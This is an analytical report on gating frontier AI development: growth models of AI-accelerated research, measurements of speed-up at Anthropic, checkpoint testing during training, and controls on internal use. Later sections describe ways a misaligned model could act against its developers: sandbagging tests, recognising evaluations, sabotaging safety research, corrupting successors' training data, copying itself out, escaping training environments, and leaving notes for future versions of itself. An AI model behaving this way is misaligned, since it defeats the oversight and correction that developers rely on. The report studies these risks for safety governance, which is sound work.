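With a 4-times safety margin and a test every six months, both developers are within the margin at the first test. By the second test, the developer with *r* = 2 has exceeded it by a factor of five, while the other has used less than half of it (on a logarithmic scale). These figures cover software only. If computation also triples each year, every six-month figure rises by a factor of 1.7, and both developers exceed the 4-times margin in the first six months.

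The first test gives little warning because the two results, 3.2 and 2.6, differ by only about one month of progress. The 95% interval around Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's capability index was about six months wide, and a developer with that much uncertainty could not tell which case it was in.

Testing more often helps for a while. With a test every two months, the developer with *r* = 2 would see growth of 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.4 times in the first five intervals. That trend is visible, but growth of 4.9 times in months 11 and 12 would then exceed the margin.

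The formula for *r* = 2 reaches infinity shortly before the end of month 14, which no real system can do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that such a model can still describe part of the path well, just as exponential growth describes the start of an epidemic. He also warns that nobody can tell from the returns over a limited period whether a process will explode.

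### What the published models predict

Chan and colleagues apply this equation to historical data, using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace would be ten times higher after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

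With these values, software efficiency grows 2.6 times in the first six months, 4.9 times in the next six and almost 150 times in the six after that. Growth in the first six months is the same as in the case above where progress slows down.

The estimate of *r* is weak. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists usually expect duplicated work to pull λ below 1. Chan and colleagues note that computation grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and tools, and including them would make *r* higher.

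Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has worked on several such models. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth considered AI systems that shorten their own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. According to Ord, they did not expect this to continue indefinitely. Later work with Thomas Houlden modelled a mix of human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as the software became more efficient. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Houlden and two economists added hardware research. It found that automating software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion, even if some tasks remained difficult to automate.

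Ord thinks models like these make extreme outcomes look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a model has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can improve the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time and proves that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a lower limit, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't head towards infinity at a fixed date. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while the cycles shorten, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

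Ord's result makes the most extreme curves less likely, but it matters less for a gate than for a long-range forecast. A gate can fail once growth between two tests exceeds the developer's safety margin, and faster exponential growth is enough to exceed it. Ord also expects the feedback loop to bring larger jumps in ability from one release to the next.

The most detailed attempt to connect the loop to current data is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists and AI researchers whose lead author works at METR. They ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no staff and no chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

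return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. They set the first at 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. For the third, they use an estimate of about 6.5 from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research about 15% more productive.

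They compare this with what seems to have happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is also probably too high.

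This result depends heavily on its first input. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that all software improvements together are worth a factor of ten a year. Using ten instead of three would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. If the true productivity gain were twofold, it would come to about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. Two of the authors, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

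The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model in which research labour and computation combine to produce progress. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, this simpler model predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, and suggest that AI could handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

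### What could slow the loop

The growth model includes only research effort and the supply of ideas. Its most debated omission is computation for experiments. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and if the hardware supply were fixed, millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%.

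Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The results were inconclusive because they depend on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs to stay useful. If they must, the data suggest software alone cannot produce an explosion.

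Better algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves. They reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they make frontier training runs more efficient by the same factor, so experiments that have to keep pace with those runs need as much compute as before. A better reply is that researchers can often run small experiments and extrapolate. They already extrapolate from very small scales, and AI researchers might learn to do it more reliably.

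Some discoveries only help substantially on large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains over older designs when training uses a lot of computation, but only small gains otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training computation. Further progress would then depend on new chips, however many AI researchers a company had.

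Tasks that only people can do are another limit. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts, with fast progress on the parts AI is good at, then a stall until it learns to help with the rest. Davidson and others respond in their 2026 paper that the remaining tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

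Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for the largest. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training, or by making training efficient enough to finish sooner. No one knows how far either approach can go. A three-month minimum would rule out Ord's most explosive cases, but two generations of models would still fit between tests six months apart.

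Data may limit some abilities more than others. Models can learn programming, mathematics and much of AI research from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. Biology depends more on slow and costly experiments. Faster AI development could therefore push a model past a threshold for AI research or hacking well before it passes one for biological weapons.

These objections make an unlimited explosion less likely than the simple equation suggests. They are less reassuring about capability gates, because a gate can fail after a few months of fast growth even if a bottleneck soon ends the acceleration.

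### From personal productivity to overall progress

Asking staff how much AI helps them is the easiest way to estimate the progress multiplier, but people judge this badly. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on real programming tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed they had been faster (METR, 2026). In a follow-up late in 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but the intervals for both estimates included zero. The follow-up also suffered from selection bias, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out.

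People also tend to report speed when the important quantity is value. A researcher can use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but might not have thought it worth a week's work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers before individual staff.

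Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reported a poll in which staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. But the company concluded that overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. Research also depends on computing power, and AI was helping more with engineering than with deciding what to try. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would require individual productivity gains about ten times larger than those it saw.

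Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion. Its author thinks that making researchers 40 times as fast would far more than double the rate of progress, and that making them about five times as fast would be enough to double it. The AI Futures Project's model implies that doubling progress would require making them about eight times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested calculating the overall speed-up as the labour speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computation to the power 0.45, which puts the required labour speed-up at 3.5 times.

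The table shows how much the results depend on this choice. It assumes that overall progress rises as a fixed power of personal productivity, with computation unchanged.

| Conversion | Personal gain that doubles progress | Multiplier if staff are 4 times as productive | Multiplier if staff are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times | 1.6 | 2.3 |
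| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The same answer from staff could therefore mean either that progress is 30% faster or that it is more than twice as fast. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk and that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI research was fully automated.

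Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, total output in a standard economic model would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

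The estimated gain changes more if the extra code is worth less. AI often writes longer programs to do the same thing, and people ask it for programs they barely need. Correcting for length alone could bring the gain down to about two. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, a gain of 2.8 makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

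### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a more direct measurement, based on how quickly the models themselves had improved. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw data on training and computation, along with the test results of unreleased models.

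They found that the company's models had gained points on its capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had sped up about two times, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

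The progress multiplier is somewhat lower than 1.9 because part of the acceleration had other causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace, and the multiplier is about 1.6 relative to the earlier period. By then, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Taken at face value, that figure fits Anthropic's own conversion in the table. If one of the other conversions is right, they were actually only about 2.4 to 4 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

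Up to September, the released models suggested only a single step, at Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step no longer explains the scores once those models are included. Anyone who tracks only released models will therefore learn of an acceleration months after it begins.

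If a developer's effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, 1.9 times the usual pace means it grows about 65-fold. A fourfold margin then lasts 4 months instead of 7.6. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the usual pace, the margin lasts from 5.8 down to 2.5 months. These figures assume that a point on the index still represents the same gain in effective compute as before.

METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks, and that growth before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times during the work.

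Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

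A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic was also adding computation, and a company can speed up by giving more of it to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computation used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. That growth must slow, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

The measurement arrived earlier than many people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that models able to double the pace of research might appear in early 2028. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People disagree about whether the acceleration crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

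### A gate on the rate of progress

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes a gate based on the speed of a company's software progress, whereas most gates test what a model can do. The capability threshold is AI that could make the company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result would halve every four months if it previously halved every 12. Better training algorithms alone would then raise effective compute eightfold in a year, which Forethought compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without more chips.

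The alert threshold is a doubling of the pace of software progress. A company would measure its progress every two months, and the alert would go off if it had made three years' worth of progress at the old pace in 18 months or less and AI was plausibly the cause. The long period makes it less likely that a run of luck would trigger the alert. If AI was very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months would be enough. In either case, the company would pause development unless strong safeguards were already in place.

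In the first worked case, the alert comes too late because an average over a past period always lags behind a rising rate. If progress was steady before the loop began and *r* is 2, the pace reaches three times its old level after 9.1 months. The 18-month rule triggers after about 12.2 months, when the pace is already nine times the old one, and a measurement at month 12 would come just too early to trigger it. The six-month rule triggers after 9.4 months, and a company measuring every two months would detect this at month 10, when the pace is 3.7 times the old one.

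Forethought anticipated this problem and added a second alert, based on ability. A company might choose ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own could not triple the pace. A model that could do five would trigger a pause. If the company still doubted that the model could speed up research much, it could give a few employees access and run a controlled trial. If it then went ahead, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause. Because the ability-based alert can come before any acceleration, companies should rely mainly on it and use the measured pace to check whether the tasks were well chosen.

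The safeguards would require the company to have security good enough to stop a well-resourced government from stealing the model, and enough monitoring and control to prevent a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors. An outside organisation would have to approve major decisions, including any to advance capabilities rapidly. The company would also work out how fast it could advance while its tests and reviews still kept up, and set that as its speed limit. In terms of the margin condition, this limit is the highest growth rate the company's margin can absorb between tests.

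A gate of this kind needs an agreed measure of progress and a fixed baseline period. Software progress includes better prompts, tools and fine-tuning as well as more efficient training, and no standard measure combines them. Forethought used 2020 to 2023 as its baseline, while METR measured Anthropic against March 2024 to October 2025, and a company could pass or fail depending on which period it chose. The gate also has to cover the internal models, since the acceleration appeared in them first.

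Modelling this also needs data that companies mostly keep to themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

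Forethought would let a company exceed its speed limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. That exception would be hard to apply honestly, because companies can estimate roughly how many chips a rival owns but cannot see how fast its software is improving. Each could suspect the other of racing ahead, and neither could prove it unless an outside body measured both.

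## Testing checkpoints while a model is still in training

Testing checkpoints during a training run divides the large capability jump between two finished models into smaller steps, so a model is less likely to pass both the alert threshold and the capability threshold between one test and the next. It also lets the developer react before spending the whole training budget.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, was an early proposal of this kind. It recommended that developers study weaker models before a large run to forecast what the new model would be able to do. Researchers could then test for dangerous abilities at regular intervals during the run. Sufficiently worrying results would be a reason to delay a planned run or pause one already under way.

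### Building the gate into the run

Developers can do much of the work before training starts. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can set thresholds, match safeguards to them, and use smaller models to predict which thresholds the run will cross, all without the finished model. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must have a specified level of security in place, meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Because the developer has already fixed the trigger and the response, a program can check the score automatically.

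During training, software saves a checkpoint on a schedule, say every four or five days, and copies it to a separate group of chips. A second program gives the copy a few hundred automatically graded tasks and compares the scores with the alert threshold and the forecast. Forecasts for single abilities can be far off, so a score that differs from the forecast is only a reason to look more closely.

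If the scores are below the alert threshold and close to the forecast, training continues. Otherwise the program notifies the testing team, starts the full tests and blocks the next step. A named person lifts the block after reading the results.

It is safer for permission to train to expire automatically. For example, the software might need a new approval to continue past day 60. A crashed test program or an unanswered message would then stop the run, whereas the same faults would let it continue if someone had to press a button to stop it.

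The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, so tests for it can come later. Tests for autonomous action and for deceiving testers should come earlier, because a model with these abilities could cause trouble inside the company. Tests should also come early for abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole the weights.

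The developer can block several things, and most of them leave other work free to continue:

| What the developer holds back | When this helps | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Computation beyond an approved amount | Longer training alone could take the model past the threshold | Training up to the limit |
| The next training phase, such as reinforcement learning | The model is stronger than forecast at the end of a phase | Tests and safety research on the saved checkpoint |
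| Tools or network access | The model must be able to act to cause the harm, as in hacking | Training on tasks that need neither |
| Release to employees | The run is finished, but the results are unclear | Further testing by a small team |

OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026. As a rule, it now trains frontier models without live internet access, which it described in November as the responsible approach.

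A block gives the developer time to decide what to change. Shevlane and colleagues suggest finding out why the ability appeared, then adjusting the data, tasks or training method, or settling for a smaller model. They warn against changes that only improve the test score. If a developer trains a model to fail its hacking tasks, for instance, the model will pass the gate but may be no less dangerous.

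### How far training gets during a test

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and uses the same amount of computation every day. If the developer starts a three-week test of the day-45 checkpoint on day 45, the results arrive on day 66. By then the run has used 66/45, or about 1.47, times as much computation as it had by day 45. In general, if a test of the current checkpoint starts on day *t* and takes *d* days, the run's total computation grows by a factor of 1 + *d*/*t* before the results arrive.

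| Test starts on | Growth during a 3-day test | Growth during a 21-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 1.20 times | 2.40 times |
| Day 30 | 1.10 times | 1.70 times |
| Day 45 | 1.07 times | 1.47 times |
| Day 60 | 1.05 times | 1.35 times |

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated tests take days. Fuller tests of whether a model gives an attacker the skills they lack take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings need follow-up. Three weeks is therefore realistic for a disputed result.

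Growth within a single run can be much faster than a yearly average suggests. Anthropic's first policy left room for computation to grow by a factor of 1.5 during the tests, which would take 2.2 months at ninefold annual growth. But if a 90-day run uses ten times the previous model's computation, with the same algorithms, it reaches four times that model's total on day 36, which triggers a test, and six times, the policy's full safety margin, on day 54. That leaves only 18 days for the test. If the previous model tested just below the alert threshold, the results of a three-week test would arrive three days after the new model reached the capability threshold.

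A developer that gets an alert on day 45 can stop the run until the full results arrive, which moves the finish from day 90 to day 111. If the chips cost $1 million a day, leaving them idle for those three weeks costs $21 million. Shevlane and colleagues recommend having other useful projects ready for the idle chips and not promising customers or investors a model on a certain date. With those preparations, the delay is the main remaining drawback.

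If the run continues and the full test clears the model, the developer loses no time or computation. If the test confirms the danger, the developer can return to the day-45 checkpoint and discard 21 days of training. If one alert in five is real, continuing wastes about four days of computation per alert on average, while stopping delays the run by 21 days every time. Continuing is therefore usually better if wasted computation and delay are the only considerations.

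The safety argument depends on what the model is doing during those three weeks. In pre-training it only predicts text, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights, and the developer can tighten security without stopping training. In reinforcement learning the model may be running code and using tools, and going back to an older checkpoint doesn't undo anything it did to other computers. A reasonable default is to continue pre-training under tighter security as long as the safety margin allows, and to stop any reinforcement learning that involves the ability in question.

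A developer can also set a limit on further training in advance. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are not yet at the frontier, the developer writes a safety case before scaling up a leading model. The safety case states how much more training would be safe, and an outside organisation must approve it. Training can then continue up to that limit while the tests run. The developer must also halt if, within four weeks of starting the full tests, it cannot confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If the full tests began on day 45 of the 90-day run, the four weeks would end on day 73. The run would then have used 1.6 times as much computation as it had by day 45, so the approved limit would have to allow for at least that much.

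These calculations suit pre-training better than reinforcement learning, which may add too little to the total computation to trigger a test. During reinforcement learning, the developer can instead count only the computation used in that phase, or test after a fixed number of days. Campos and colleagues want developers to specify both how much effective compute can grow and how much time can pass between tests.

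### False alarms and missed gains

More frequent tests shorten the gap between checkpoints, but they also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checkpoints is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If the developer tests four abilities at each checkpoint, there are 80 chances for an error, and the chance of at least one rises to 98%. Reusing the same tasks makes the errors less independent, which lowers these figures somewhat, but an error at one checkpoint then tends to recur at the next.

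Automated tests often contain few tasks, which is part of the problem. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error in a score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks. For 100 tasks and a pass rate near 20%, it is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. A model with a true pass rate of 20% will usually score between 12% and 28%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is larger, at 5.7 points, so a rise from 20% to 28% between two checkpoints could easily be chance.

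One remedy is to set a stricter limit for each test. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run at about 5%, the developer divides 5% by the 20 checkpoints and allows each test a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. With an expected pass rate of 20%, this raises the alert threshold from 27 correct answers out of 100 to 32. The higher threshold also makes the test miss more real gains.

Two-stage testing avoids much of this loss. The developer keeps the lower limit for the smaller test and runs a larger one if that test raises an alarm. In the table, the second stage has 400 new tasks and confirms the alarm if the model solves at least 94 of them.

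| True pass rate | Alarm at 27 of 100 | Alarm at 32 of 100 | 27 of 100, then 94 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as forecast | 6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 36% | 7% | 28% |
| 30% | 78% | 37% | 77% |
| 40% | Over 99% | 96% | Over 99% |
| At least one false alarm in 20 checkpoints | 68% | 6% | 5% |

(The false-alarm rates differ slightly from the targets because a model can only solve a whole number of tasks.)

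The two-stage test and the stricter limit produce about the same number of false alarms, but the two-stage test is twice as likely to detect a rise to 30%. It also requires little extra testing, since a run that stays on forecast will trigger the larger test only about once.

If an improvement lasts, a less sensitive test will usually still detect it, but later. With a checkpoint every four and a half days and independent errors, the developer would need an average of 1.3 tests to notice a rise to 30% with the lower limit and 2.7 with the higher one. The difference is about six and a half days, which on day 45 means another 14% of computation. That is within a fourfold margin, but a developer with a much smaller margin should accept more false alarms to detect improvements sooner.

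Two-stage testing misses any capability that the automated first stage doesn't measure. If the automated tasks cover only known software flaws, a model could learn to find new ones without triggering the second stage. The developer should also run the full tests at a few fixed points in training, regardless of the automated scores. The second stage also needs new tasks, because a model that has seen the answers to the old ones will pass both stages.

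Changes in the test can look like changes in the model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews how engineers manage reinforcement learning runs, cites findings that reasoning scores shift with the prompt format, the software configuration and the settings for generating answers. The developer has to keep these fixed for the whole run, or retest older checkpoints after changing any of them.

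The survey also cites evidence that an overall score can hide the loss of answers a model used to get right. It can hide a dangerous gain in the same way. If a model learns to solve five hard hacking tasks but forgets how to solve five easy ones, its total stays the same. A developer can detect the change by keeping the result of every task.

### Why unfinished checkpoints score low

A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually scores lower than a finished model with the same underlying knowledge. Much of the difference comes from the lack of post-training. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may respond to an exam question by writing another one. It has also had little practice in following instructions or using tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmarks may be uninformative for early-stage models that haven't been fine-tuned.

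The unfinished training schedule also lowers the score. A setting called the learning rate controls how much each batch of examples changes the weights. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of the run, which lets the weights settle and improves the model's predictions. A checkpoint from day 45 hasn't had that final phase, so it tends to do worse than a model from a run planned to last 45 days.

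Elicitation is also often weaker for a new checkpoint than for the last model, because testers have had only days, rather than months, to find good prompts and tools for it. The difference is larger when a test saves compute by giving the model one short attempt at each task.

To correct for this, the developer can finish training a copy of the model. It takes the day-45 checkpoint, lowers the learning rate over a few days on separate chips, adds a short round of post-training and tests the result. The original run continues unchanged. Doing this every four days would take too much compute, so it makes sense to finish a copy only for the full tests and run the lighter tests on the raw checkpoint.

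The developer can estimate the correction for the cheap tests from its previous model. Suppose a raw checkpoint of that model performed only as well as a finished model trained with half the computation. The test then understates effective compute by a factor of two, so *U* = 2 in the margin condition. If training continues during a three-week test that starts on day 45, compute grows by a further factor of 1.47. Together, these reduce a 4-times margin to 4/(2 × 1.47), or about 1.4. The correction becomes outdated as post-training improves, because better post-training gets more capability from the same checkpoint.

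Anthropic recognised most of these problems in its 2023 policy. It committed to fine-tuning models in the middle of a run before testing them, and expected it might later adjust the tasks' difficulty to suit an unfinished model. It considered giving checkpoints the full fine-tuning at higher safety levels. Its planned autonomy test also allowed for the possibility that testers would fail to draw out a model's full ability. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, each with a budget of about $1,000, because Anthropic thought a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. Such a model would pass a task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

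A score far below the forecast also calls for an investigation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence that they lack an ability.

### What developers have published

Google says that when a post-training run ends, its staff check for a "material" change in capability by comparing checkpoints with the last one that was fully assessed. They look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous abilities, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the critical levels.

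Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one is a good choice because it catches small gains that add up. If six updates each add two points to a score, no single update looks important, but the sixth version is 12 points above the last fully assessed one. However, the check comes after a post-training run is complete, so it would not detect a jump early in the run until the run had ended. The framework requires the full assessment only before external deployment. Google says that it manages risk on various checkpoints throughout development "as appropriate", but gives no schedule and no figure for how large a change must be to count as material.

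Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detail about a particular model. Anthropic tested several snapshots, its word for checkpoints, and based its conclusions on both the candidates for release and the trends it saw during training. For the automated tests on biological and chemical weapons, it reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is cautious because the highest of several scores tends to overstate capability. For example, if five equally capable snapshots are each given a test with a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will on average be almost 5 points too high.

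The slower tests in this area, including trials with human participants, used an earlier snapshot from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The company chose it using automated tests and what staff knew about the differences between snapshots, and concluded that it was about as capable as the released model. This makes it practical to fit a long test into a short schedule, but it relies on the automated tests to show that nothing important changed afterwards. In hacking, one early checkpoint of the same model was much weaker than the version that partners later received. Anthropic also acknowledged that, late in its testing, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

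The card does not disclose how often Anthropic took snapshots or what result would have stopped the run. Under its current policy, Anthropic no longer promises a test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and a 90-day run could begin and end between two of its risk reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves "relevant" decisions about developing models, and the company may well test more often than it has promised.

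OpenAI's recent publications focus more on how a model behaves during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says it is still working towards full safety cases and writing the framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

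The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers would monitor a model's actions live, using a system designed to miss as few harmful ones as possible. A serious alert would page a member of staff and automatically pause the affected run. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests and set levels that block progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

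An automatic pause of this kind can stop a run as soon as the model tries to get out of its test environment, while a three-week capability test may still be under way. But the pause responds to what a model does, so a model that has gained a dangerous ability and not used it won't trigger the alert, and a developer needs capability tests as well.

By November, OpenAI required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, to check that the environment can contain the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes monitoring during training among its main methods, alongside fixed tests and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour.

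Industry guidance is also incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum reported in April 2025 that some developers had begun building dashboards that show capability scores in real time, but that this was not yet established practice. It also thought that testing models during training raised technical problems that needed more research. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's framework as recommending thorough testing at "a relatively high frequency" during development. The researchers gave that framework 10% for how it accounts for later improvements to a model, because it included no safety margin, confidence level or forecast.

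None of the three large developers has published a complete description of a gate for a training run, including the test schedule, the scores that trigger an alert and the false-alarm rate the developer accepts. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much capability a model could gain between tests, or how likely the developer is to notice.

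## Controlling the step from training to use inside the company

When a training run ends, the company's staff are usually the first to use the new model. They ask it to write code and run experiments, often giving it access to internal systems, and this can go on for weeks before anyone decides whether to release it. An internal gate requires tests and safeguards before staff can use the model for practical work.

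### Why a gate at release comes too late

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written by a member of the AI Futures Project and published in AI Futures Notes, points out that the public still did not have the model four months after staff got access. If a company's only gate is at release, the test results arrive after the model has done months of work inside the company.

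METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned early on that using a powerful model internally could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing its weights could, because someone might steal them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expected AI companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first.

A release gate can help prevent harms that require many outsiders to have access, but not harm the model could cause from inside the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes six ways a misaligned model could cause such internal harm. It could do poor work on safety research in general or undermine particular safety projects. It could leave hidden flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. It could also copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside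 it without permission. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but said the model had the opportunity to take most of these actions, so the company could not rule out any of the six based on access limits alone.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that a model could sabotage research by altering a few numbers, hiding an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards dead ends. This would be hard to notice in work where nobody yet knows the right answer. The article also cites a Reuters report that a model in use inside OpenAI had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself.

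AI Futures Notes extends the argument to a company that lets a misaligned model do most of its AI research. If that model builds a more capable successor, the successor's goals will depend on the first model. By the time the successor reaches a release gate, it may be able to pass for safe, and the company may badly want to sell it. The company therefore has a better chance of stopping the problem before the first model starts doing research.

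The author tentatively concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, because the delay leaves the public with a poor idea of what AI can do. He accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. His argument seems better for adding an earlier gate than for dropping the one at public release, at least for abilities such as help with biological weapons, where wide access is the main danger.

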